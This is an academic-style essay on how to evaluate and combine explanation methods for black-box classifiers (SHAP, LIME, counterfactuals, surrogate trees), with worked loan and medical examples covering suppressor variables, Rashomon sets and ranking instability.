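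In *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*, Gueguen (2022) makes a similar case for testing each method before comparing them, using measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. Measurements based on the early universe give 67.4 km/s/Mpc, while those based on pulsating stars called Cepheids give 74.0. New measurements presented in 2019 included 73.3 from gravitational lenses, 73.3 from another type of pulsating star and 73.9 from natural microwave lasers. Many took this agreement as a sign of a crisis in cosmology. Gueguen argues that agreement becomes meaningful only after a successful search for unknown errors in each technique.

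The criteria can reject correct explanations. In a linear classifier, the plain gradient is the same for every applicant because the classifier applies the same weights to everyone. This explanation is exactly right, but it violates the requirement that different cases get different explanations. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, either by requiring only that shared explanations be improbable or by listing regions where explanations may coincide, but for a linear classifier the exception would have to cover every pair of applicants. The stability requirement can also reject correct explanations near a sharp threshold, where two similar applicants may need different explanations.

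Wrong explanations can also meet Schuster and Boge's criteria. Suppose a classifier judges real applicants by their sex but judges the composite inputs that SHAP and LIME construct by income and history. The two methods could then give stable explanations that agree with each other and differ sensibly between applicants, without revealing the discrimination. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness, and offer their criteria only as necessary conditions for trust. But they also consider consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because the correct explanation is usually unknown. This is too pessimistic about classifiers that an auditor can run, since the auditor can check many specific claims directly.

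Schuster and Boge concede that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria is a bad sign. Future tests on classifiers where the right answer is known will have to measure how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correct explanations. Xu and colleagues' voting experiments provide indirect evidence. Groups of methods with similar rankings usually gave better explanations than all ten methods together, but the researchers judged quality by masking parts of images, without a known correct answer.

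In principle, researchers could use a simple, direct test to measure how much the methods' common errors reduce the value of their agreement. They could build many classifiers, record which features several methods all flag, and count how many of those features really matter. With three methods and the numbers from the example, the share of features flagged by all three that really matter would be about 95% if errors were independent and 70% if a quarter of cases had the shared fault.

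### When the methods disagree

Explanation methods often conflict. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that when methods conflict, robustness is "worse than useless", because different kinds of evidence cannot be combined coherently. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) quotes this claim but defends robustness as an aim of research, with examples from clinical studies.

Conflicting results are easy to combine if the methods' error rates are known and their errors are independent. In the original example, if two methods flag a feature and a third doesn't, the probability that it matters is 0.67. Stegenga's objection is serious for explanation methods because neither condition usually holds. An analyst may not even know whether two methods conflict because one is wrong or because they measure different things.

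Anyone who offers agreement between methods as evidence should report the results of every method they tried. Suppose an analyst runs ten independent methods, three of them flag income, and the report mentions only those three. A reader who thinks the analyst ran just three methods will put the probability that income matters at 0.95. If the reader knew that the other seven methods had not flagged income, the probability would be only 0.003. Even a feature that doesn't matter has a 62% chance of being flagged by at least three of the ten methods.

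## How partial explanations can complement one another

Several explanation methods can be useful together without agreeing, because each can rule out possibilities that the others leave open. The small loan classifier, here called the AND classifier, approves applicants who have both a high income and a good repayment history. Another bank's OR classifier approves anyone with at least one of these advantages. For an applicant who has both, compared with a baseline who has neither, income and history get Shapley values of 1/2 each from the AND classifier, as before. They also get 1/2 each from the OR classifier, because whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

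Counterfactual explanations separate the two classifiers. The AND bank would deny this applicant a loan if either income or history were bad, and the OR bank only if both were. But a counterfactual explanation is not enough by itself either. Four classifiers approve an applicant with both advantages and deny one with neither:

| Who gets a loan | Attributions (income, history) | Would a low income alone reverse the approval? |
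|---|---|---|
| Applicants with both advantages (AND) | (1/2, 1/2) | yes |
| Applicants with at least one (OR) | (1/2, 1/2) | no |
| Applicants with a high income | (1, 0) | yes |
| Applicants with a good history | (0, 1) | no |

Suppose a classifier approves an applicant who has a high income and a second favorable feature. It might require both features (AND), either one (OR), or only a high income. Equal Shapley values for the two features are consistent with AND and OR, but not with the income-only classifier. If a counterfactual explanation also shows that a low income alone would reverse the approval, that rules out OR, so the two explanations together leave only AND.

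This argument works only if every explanation is correct. An incorrect one can rule out the true classifier, and each added explanation increases that risk. If three explanations are each correct with probability 0.9 and their errors are independent, all three are correct only 73% of the time. An analyst with estimated attributions should therefore rule out only classifiers whose exact attributions lie well outside the range found in repeated runs.

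### Interactions between features

An interaction measure shows how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction $I$ is 1 for AND, where neither feature changes the output alone, and −1 for OR, where either feature is enough alone. It is 0 for the other two classifiers. The baseline output, the attributions and the interaction together determine every output in the table. For example, the output for an applicant with only a high income is $f(0,0)+\phi_{\text{income}}-I/2$, which is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. For the classifier that blocks card payments when card and buyer come from different countries, both features have an attribution of 0, but their interaction is 2.

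Now add savings as a third yes-or-no feature. The interaction of two features can then depend on the third, so one averages it over the cases where the third feature is absent and present. There are 64 classifiers that approve an applicant with all three advantages and deny one with none, and ten of them give each feature an attribution of 1/3. Four of the ten are:

| Advantages needed for a loan | Each attribution | Interaction of each pair | Fewest changes that reverse the approval |
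|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at least one | 1/3 | −1/2 | 3 |
| at least two | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| exactly one or all three | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns together separate all four classifiers, though no single column does. The classifier in the bottom row would be a strange choice for a bank, since it denies loans to people with two advantages. Yet its attributions and interactions match those of the sensible rule above it, and only the counterfactuals differ.

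If the applicant learns, for each advantage, whether losing it alone would reverse the approval, eight of the 64 classifiers remain possible. If the applicant also knows that the attributions are equal, at most two remain, and the applicant can then use the interactions to identify the right one.

### What remains open with many features

With three features, an analyst could skip the explanations and list all eight outputs. With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the baseline's, but the baseline output, the attributions and the pairwise interactions come to only $1+10+45=56$ numbers. If the classifier returns a score, infinitely many scoring rules produce the same 56 numbers, because they can differ in how three or more features interact. With twenty features, there are 211 numbers for more than a million combinations.

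Shapley values are also based only on the applicant's feature values and the baseline's. If the applicant's income is 40 and the baseline's is 60, the Shapley values don't show what the classifier does at 50. A counterfactual explanation can show this, but only for one particular change to the applicant's features.

No practical collection of explanations will reconstruct a large black-box classifier, but a collection can still answer a narrower question. For example, to tell an applicant whether a guarantor would help, the explanations only need to rule out the candidate classifiers that give the wrong answer to that question.

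### Rudin's objection and the idealization reply

Using the sum of SHAP's attributions as a simple substitute for the classifier leads to mistakes. The sum is $\tfrac12 z_1+\tfrac12 z_2$ for both the AND and OR classifiers. For an applicant with only one advantage, it gives 1/2, but the AND classifier outputs 0 and the OR classifier outputs 1.

Cynthia Rudin made an influential objection of this kind in 2019. According to *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), she argued that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" and that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the classifier on every input could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which ones.

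Defenders of explanation methods reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan explains that the false assumption makes the factors that matter easier to see than they would be in a more accurate equation.

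Will Fleisher applied this idea to explanation methods in 2022. In Sullivan's summary of the argument, methods such as LIME simplify the classifier, pick out the features that make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern behind the decision. If LIME gives zero weight to a feature that the classifier uses, the weight is literally false, but the user may correctly learn that the feature hardly matters near this input. LIME also ignores large changes to the input, which may suit an applicant who can make only small ones.

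The gas law shows that a description can help people understand something without being accurate in every case. Rudin's objection therefore fails as an argument against all simplified explanations. But a particular LIME explanation may still distort something important.

Oh also replies that a simple model scientists can read only approximates the world, just as an explanation only approximates a black box. Oh thinks both can be valuable if users can test them and know where they depart from the truth. This comparison works better for scientists than for banks. If a bank decides with a readable linear model, the model's terms are the actual basis of the decision, even if the model predicts defaults badly. With a black box, the bank can be wrong about how it reached the decision as well as about who will default.

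An explanation does not have to substitute for the classifier. The attribution of 1/2 to income is exactly right as an average of marginal contributions, and a counterfactual is right if someone has checked it by running the classifier on the changed input. The only mistake is using the sum of the attributions to predict other outputs.

Rudin's practical advice remains strong where a simple model performs as well as a black box. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes work by Jung and colleagues on 165,000 court cases in which judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Simple rules that used only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests with 64 features. A court that used such a rule would not need a separate explanation that might be wrong.

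### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Some distortions do mislead. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km, while deposits from farms spread much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the distortion was later removed. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but the Dutch model distorted something that mattered to the question it was meant to answer.

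To tell the two kinds of case apart, Sullivan proposes checking an explanation method in stages. Researchers first state the explanation's purpose, such as helping someone understand or reverse a decision. They then say what kind of idealization the method uses and why it suits that purpose. Next, they choose a standard, turn it into a rule they can test by experiment, and see whether the method passes. Finally, they check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits, since a loan applicant doesn't know when LIME breaks down the way a physicist knows when the ideal gas law does.

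Sullivan assumes for the evaluation that LIME and SHAP aim at minimalist idealization, which keeps only the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest. One possible rule, called "map", requires the simplified model to give the same output as the black box for every input. Another is the elimination rule, adapted from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let $X$ be all the features of an input, $b$ the black box, and $I_e$ the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

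$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subseteq I_e$$

so removing any group of supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged.

The payment classifier shows why the elimination rule covers every group of features. SHAP gave both the card and the buyer a value of 0. If an analyst replaces both with the baseline's values, the payment still goes through, so the explanation seems to pass. But if the analyst replaces only the card, the classifier blocks the payment, so the explanation fails the rule.

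An explanation can also pass the rule but fail to show that the classifier uses a feature. For example, applicant B is self-employed, and B's employment had an attribution of 0. This explanation passes because B has high savings and a high income, so changing B's employment doesn't change the approval. Employment still matters for many other applicants.

The rule can take a lot of computation to apply. If an explanation marks 15 features as irrelevant, there are 32,767 groups of them to check. The rule also requires choosing values to replace the removed features, as SHAP does.

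Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP run a considerable risk of failing as minimalist idealizations. The evidence on the map rule is a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule, and instead cites indirect evidence from attacks on LIME and SHAP, such as the one by Slack and colleagues. These attacks prove that failure is possible, but not how often it happens with classifiers that were not designed to deceive. The map rule is also a harsh test for local explanations, and Sullivan accepts that matching outputs would not by itself show users the reasons for a decision.

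A different risk with counterfactual explanations is that they can hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose an applicant's sex was the main reason for a rejection, but a higher income would also have reversed it. Advice to earn more may be useful, but as an explanation of the decision it would conceal the discrimination. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as the applicant is told that it is a recommendation and does not give the main reason.

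### Using several incompatible models

As one remedy, Sullivan considers treating LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together as what Weisberg calls a multiple-model idealization, in which no single method has to capture everything. Chemists, for example, use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, although the two make incompatible assumptions. Each explanation method would then need to meet only the standard for its own purpose. A collection of methods is also harder to manipulate. Sullivan notes that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME.

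*Model Pluralism* (Veit, 2019) reviews Weisberg's reasons for using several models. Weather forecasters predict better with a set of models than with the best single one, and groups of simple models can also make a theory more general. The forecasting reason does not apply to classifiers, because anyone who wants a classifier's output can run it. More relevant is a point Veit quotes from Levins, that people can cope with only a few variables at a time. A black box's parameters describe it completely, but nobody can take them all in, so people have to study it through several simpler descriptions.

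The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that multiple-model idealization is "a sort of dustbin category", because it reveals nothing about the idealizations it contains. Veit agrees, but takes this as support for a stronger pluralism, on which scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. Veit compares these models to the tools a handyman uses to repair a sink. Potochnik's point also applies to explanation methods, since grouping LIME and SHAP under one label does not show what each distorts or which questions each can answer. And unlike a handyman, who can see whether the sink still leaks, users of explanations need to arrange a test to find out whether the methods worked.

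Sullivan points out that a collection of explanations needs an aggregation rule for weighing models that conflict. The AND and OR example suggests that weighing is often unnecessary. Each exact explanation is a condition on the classifier, and the analyst keeps the possible classifiers that meet all the conditions. Exact explanations of the same classifier cannot contradict one another, because that classifier meets every condition. If no possible classifier meets them all, someone has estimated or interpreted at least one explanation wrongly, and averaging the explanations would hide the mistake.

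### Local and global explanations together

Páez recommends, at a minimum, combining local explanations with global ones. A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a black box. Páez calls it a toy surrogate if it is simple enough for non-experts, like a short list of rules or a small decision tree. For example, SHAP gave income +1/8 for the self-employed applicant A, although income had no bearing on the rejection. A small tree with the rule "if self-employed, look at savings; otherwise, look at income" would show that income counts only for applicants who are not self-employed. But the tree alone would not show how A's result compares with the average.

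In this case the tree is identical to the classifier. A surrogate tree would only approximate a real black box, and Páez argues that it would fit neither of the usual types of idealization. Galilean idealizations make a problem tractable, and scientists hope to remove them once they have better methods. But removing a surrogate's simplifications would turn it back into the black box. Minimalist idealizations must identify the factors that truly make a difference, but many surrogates with different features can be equally accurate. Páez concludes that a surrogate's value depends on what people can do with it.

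That conclusion is sensible, but equally accurate surrogates may not explain the black box equally well. If two features nearly always have the same value and each surrogate uses a different one, the surrogates will make almost the same predictions. An analyst can still change each feature separately to see which affects the black box, and the result may favour one surrogate.

Schuster and Boge also defend pluralism about explanations. One can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics or by following sunlight through the raindrops, and which explanation is better depends on what someone wants to know. They require methods to share a goal when people treat the methods' agreement as evidence. Explanations with different goals don't meet that requirement, but they can still complement one another.

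### Predictions that can fail

When two explanation methods conflict, an analyst can always say afterwards that they offer different perspectives, even if the real cause is a software bug. To prevent this, the analyst should state in advance which question each method answers, use the combined explanations to predict new outputs, and run the classifier to check.

In the linear score, income's SHAP attribution of −2 compares an applicant who earns 40 with the mean of 60, while its gradient of +0.1 describes the effect of a small rise. If income has the same effect throughout this range, raising it to 60 should add 2 points to the score, which one run of the classifier can test. If the score rises by only 1 point, the effect is not constant. Comparing the attribution with the gradient would also reveal a bug that reversed the attribution's sign, since +2 would imply that the applicant earns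 more than average.

The test must use inputs on which the remaining possibilities differ. In the example with three features, suppose the attributions are equal and no single change reverses the approval. The classifier must then require either at least one advantage or at least two. Testing an applicant with exactly one advantage shows which rule it uses, because only the first rule approves that applicant, whereas both approve an applicant with two.

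A high rate of correct predictions can be misleading. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time without any explanation. A fair test compares how often people predict correctly with the combined explanations, with only one, and with none.

### Whether people can use the combination

A computer can keep track of dozens of conditions on a classifier, but people may not be able to. Sullivan, citing Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, warns that several explanations can confuse and overload users, and therefore suspects that combinations may be useful only to engineers who audit models. A bank could still let an auditor use all the explanations and send the applicant only the one that answers the applicant's question.

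In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people it concerns. In the work on surrogates, Páez adds that people demonstrate understanding by correctly answering what-if questions, so researchers can test for it, but they seldom do. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study.

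Bastani and colleagues extracted a small decision tree from a random forest that classified patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes, then asked people to work out counterfactuals and identify high-risk groups. Participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. The form of an explanation therefore affects what people can infer from it. But the experiment compared the tree and the list as alternatives, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with both, or with a tree and an attribution.

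Klein and colleagues, whose study Oh describes, used attention maps and attribution methods together to examine networks for detecting signs of type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue. They then tested the resulting hypotheses on measurements of the tissue. These tests concerned the disease, so they do not show whether the combination of methods predicted the networks' outputs better than a single method would have.

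## From explanations of a model to relationships in the world

Klein and colleagues explained their networks in order to learn about diabetes, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know about the bank's classifier. Hancox-Li lists four things that an explanation in machine learning may be about:

| What the explanation is about | Example for a loan classifier |
|---|---|
| How outputs arise for inputs near a given one | What drives the scores of applicants like this one? |
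| How the model turns inputs into outputs in general | How does the score depend on income across all applicants? |
| Why an input led to its output, and what would change it | Would this applicant have got the loan with a higher income? |
| How the model captures real patterns in the data | Do people with low incomes default more often, and why? |

Running the classifier is enough to investigate every question here except the one about defaults. That one also depends on facts about borrowers.

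The term "real patterns" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed in 1991 that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list. One sentence can describe a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a thousand random digits have to be listed. A pattern can have exceptions and still be real. If borrowers who missed payments last year default far more often than others, this regularity shortens the description of the default records and helps to predict new defaults, even though many of these borrowers repay.

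A real pattern need not be causal. Missed payments may predict default because losing a job leads to both. A pattern may also hold only in the data at hand. The word "Posting" was associated with atheism in the newsgroup messages examined with LIME, but it would not help identify atheists elsewhere.

### Features that help without being informative

Suppose doctors test for a disease with a blood reading that rises if the patient is ill and also if the patient has eaten breakfast. Let $y$ be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let $d$ be 1 for patients who ate and −1 otherwise. Breakfast is unrelated to the disease, and all four combinations are equally common. A model receives the reading, $x_1=y+d$, and whether the patient ate, $x_2=d$. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ always returns $y$, so it classifies every patient correctly.

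| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, ate breakfast | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Ill, skipped breakfast | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Healthy, ate breakfast | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−1/2, −1/2) |
| Healthy, skipped breakfast | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |

For the ill patient who skipped breakfast, marginal filling-in attributes the whole output to breakfast and none to the blood reading. Other methods also give breakfast a role. The gradient is (1, −1) for every patient, and a LIME-style linear model has the same weights. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero match the marginal attributions. The smallest change that brings the output to the decision boundary at 0 alters both features by 1/2. All these methods describe the model correctly, but a researcher who concluded from their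 agreement that breakfast is associated with the disease would be wrong.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what more than ten explanation methods do with one. In their version, both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the best linear classifier is proportional to

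$$x_1-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as strong as in $x_2$, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the feature that contains all the information about the outcome. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assigned importance to the suppressor whenever the noise was correlated. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found a similar result for most of the methods it tested, using artificial data with 64 features.

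A few methods assigned no importance to the suppressor. One of them uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the example is 1 for the blood reading and 0 for breakfast. This method succeeds because the covariance depends on both the model's weights and how the features vary together in the data.

But the methods that credit breakfast are correct about the model, and even about the usefulness of asking about breakfast. With the blood reading alone, the best possible guess is right for 75% of patients, because a reading of 0 is equally common among the ill and the healthy. Breakfast alone is no better than a coin toss, but it settles the diagnosis when the reading is 0, so the two together are always right. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this conditional dependence and note that models exploit it. The only mistake is to infer that breakfast and the disease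 are associated.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think many users make that inference. They propose that a method should assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that checking models, making discoveries and finding things to change, the main uses of explanations, all require this property. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, and age then gets an attribution.

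The danger is greatest for someone looking for a treatment. If a patient lies about breakfast, only $x_2$ changes, and the model's output changes with it. Actually skipping breakfast lowers $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, which leaves both the output and the disease unchanged. A counterfactual explanation that changes $x_2$ alone is therefore correct about how the model responds to its inputs but useless as medical advice.

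The proposed property is less suitable for checking a model. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high attribution for a protected attribute such as sex may only mean that the model uses it to correct another feature. An auditor enforcing a ban on any use of the attribute would still need to know that the model uses it. The property also rules out crediting features that are informative only in combination. In the payment example, suppose the card and the buyer are each domestic half of the time, independently. Neither feature alone helps predict whether the classifier blocks a payment, although together they determine it, so a method with the property could not credit either.

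In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) look for a way to keep combinations without crediting suppressors. In their example, a blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if the patient ate nothing, 15% after 50 grams of carbohydrate, and under 0.1% after 100 grams, because a large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

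Their remedy is to treat the known features as set by an intervention rather than observed, so one imagines setting glucose to 125. A value set this way gives no information about what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill, so learning about breakfast no longer changes the probability of diabetes. Carbohydrates then get exactly 0, while glucose keeps its positive values. The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and a researcher hoping to discover causes may not have one. The result also no longer shows that a good model needs information about the patient's breakfast, because it describes diabetes rather than the model.

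### Equally good models with different explanations

Applying several explanation methods to one classifier cannot show whether the same data would have supported a quite different classifier. Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many models with different internal structures often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The models nearly as accurate as the best one are known as the Rashomon set.

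Suppose two credit agencies' records, $r_1$ and $r_2$, always agree, and a bank's score is

$$a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_2$$

Each applicant's score is the same whatever the value of $a$. But if the mean record is $\mu$, the marginal attributions are $a(r_1-\mu)$ and $(1-a)(r_2-\mu)$, so depending on $a$, either agency's record can receive all the attribution. No data on borrowers can support one value of $a$ over another, so no explanation method can reveal which record "really" predicts default.

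Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but one can often substitute for another. Hancox-Li describes work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Among models that predicted reoffending about equally well, the more important race was, the less important criminal history was. An analyst who explained one of these models could correctly report that race hardly affected it. It would not follow that race is unimportant for predicting reoffending, because another similarly accurate model relies on race more heavily.

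An analyst can report a feature's lowest and highest importance across all good models, instead of explaining just one. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici call this range model class reliance. For each credit agency's record, the range runs from zero to the importance of both records together, which shows that the bank can do without either one. A lower limit well above zero means that every good model of the kind considered relies on the feature. Agreement across models can support this kind of claim, which is about the data and not just about one model.

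Such agreement still does not rule out suppressors. In the breakfast example, $x_1-x_2$ is the only linear model that correctly predicts all four kinds of patient, so every perfect linear model gives breakfast the same weight. This agreement shows that breakfast is needed for perfect predictions from these two features, but it does not show that breakfast is associated with the disease.

Organisations can also abuse the choice among good models. A bank could train many classifiers and deploy the one whose explanation looks best, for example one that gives race little importance. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because an expert can choose one that respects known facts without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li replies that experts will often be unable to narrow the choice to one model, and the organisation will then decide. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people do respond to such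 choices. They showed participants several explanations of one bail classifier, all about equally faithful to its predictions, and the participants found those that left out race and gender much more acceptable.

Hancox-Li therefore considers it misleading to give a rejected applicant a single explanation as though it were the only one the data supported. An applicant who wants to know how the bank reached its decision needs only an explanation of the classifier it used. But applicants may take the explanation as a justification, and then it matters that the explanations of a hundred equally accurate classifiers might have been different.

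### Retraining with correlated features

A bank can move from one good model to another without intending to, simply by retraining with a new random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on how well any ranking of features can cope with this. They consider global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many people, and three properties of a ranking:

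- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features.

Suppose income is more important than the ratio of debt to income in one good model and less important in another. A complete ranking has to place one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to place the same one higher for both models. Whichever feature that is, the order is wrong for one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

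The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and its conclusion is nearly obvious, since no single ranking can match both. It is harder to establish when good models will rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that if two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, apart from ties. Two retrained models then order them differently half of the time.

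The order of two features becomes unstable only if they are both correlated and similarly important. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable because age contributed about three times as much. Conditional filling-in doesn't remove this instability if the features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles.

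The theorem doesn't rule out using SHAP to explain the classifier that a bank has deployed. If the bank replaces it with one that relies on different features, the explanation should change. Stability across models matters to someone who wants the ranking to describe borrowers. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of its kind learn from the data.

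To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 tree ensembles with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation stronger than 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

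They regard 68% as a lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. (They estimate the chance of detecting one at 60% in one passage and 32% in another.) The survey shows that contradictory rankings are common, but it doesn't establish 68% as a minimum, because errors in the other direction are also likely. If the less common order of a pair occurs in only 5% of models, it will still appear in at least three of 20 about 8% of the time, and one such pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. Datasets with many features have more pairs that can cross the threshold by chance, which may also account for part of the difference between small and large datasets.

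The instability also depends on what varies between models. Without random sampling of rows or features, the software trained the same model whatever the seed. When Caraker and colleagues instead trained on different random subsets of a breast cancer dataset, many rankings changed again. Turning off the software's randomness would therefore hide the instability from a researcher without making the ranking a better guide to the disease.

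Their remedy is to average each feature's importance over many trained models and give up completeness by reporting a tie where the order remains uncertain. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two features' average importance, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of this difference from one model to the next. The average over $M$ models then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt M$, and the chance of getting the order wrong is roughly

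$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this chance below 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. If the difference is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For two measurements of tumour size in the breast cancer data, the difference was only about 0.15 standard deviations, which would require about 120 models.

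On the German Credit dataset, job type and telephone ownership swapped ranks in 40% of single models, but their order was the same every time when importance was averaged over 25 models. Features that are exactly interchangeable have no correct order, so a tie is the correct result however many models are averaged.

Since two averages are almost never exactly equal, Caraker and colleagues treat features as tied if a significance test finds no clear difference between them. With five models, an observed difference of 0.8 standard deviations gives a test statistic of $0.8\sqrt5\approx1.8$, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the features would be tied even though one may well be more important. Tied features may also have different effects in the world. One could cause the outcome while the other is only correlated with the cause.

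The theorem concerns global importance, but applicants receive local explanations. Caraker and colleagues argue that local explanations must be at least as unstable on average, because averaging over people can only reduce the variation between models. The variation may well be larger for individuals, but whether two features swap ranks also depends on how much they differ in importance for that person. For example, someone with an average income and enormous debts may get the same top reason from every model, even if income and debt are about equally important overall.

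A simulation by Caraker and colleagues gives more direct evidence about individuals. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income (correlation 0.7), including salary and bonuses, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and compared the main reason for each denial across them. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason depended on the model. This is a serious problem for a lender who wants to give lasting reasons, although the overlapping income features make this an especially difficult case.

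Caraker and colleagues average over models of one kind, while Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average over three kinds: a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common class among the training examples most similar to it. They scale the three lists of attributions to the same length before averaging. If one model predicts the opposite class, they reverse the signs of its attributions so that all three lists refer to the same class.

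Using more varied models could help exclude patterns that only one kind of model produces. However, Vascotto and colleagues use a different explanation method for each model, so a disagreement can come from the method as well as the model. The three models also differed in training accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 91% on a census dataset. The researchers removed highly correlated features beforehand, which makes the data easier to explain but leaves out the cases where good models are most likely to contradict each other.

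### Why a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough

Suppose, then, that a model predicts perfectly, that every other good model agrees with it, and that its explanation is exactly faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even this does not justify a claim about how the world is structured. By structure they mean causes, mechanisms and what would happen under other conditions. They write the steps from the phenomenon $f$ to the model $h^*$ and its explanation $g^*$ as a chain:

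$$f\leftarrow h^*\leftarrow g^*$$

Each arrow means "approximates". Scientists test whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither test involves the structure of the phenomenon, so a model and its explanation can pass both tests perfectly even if the model doesn't reach its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

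A barometer's reading falls before a storm, so a model can use the reading to predict storms, and a faithful attribution will assign most of the prediction to it. Imagine a second world in which low readings cause storms, but readings and storms occur together exactly as often as in ours. Training would produce the same model in both worlds, with the same explanation. We could not tell from the model or its explanation which world we live in, even though changing a barometer's reading could prevent a storm only in the second.

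Some philosophers hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody understands how the process works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A forecaster may trust a reliable model's storm warning without knowing why it is right. But the record that justifies this trust contains only correct predictions, so it doesn't support claims about the mechanism that produces storms. Tracing the individual circuits of a neural network explains the network in more detail, but it doesn't support claims about the world either.

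Oh and Jin distinguish between explaining how something actually happens and explaining how it could happen. They reject using a model and its explanation alone to support a claim about how something actually happens. They accept the combination as a source of possible explanations, but only if scientists relate the result to existing theory, compare it with systems they already understand, or are able to test it. Otherwise, scientists cannot tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

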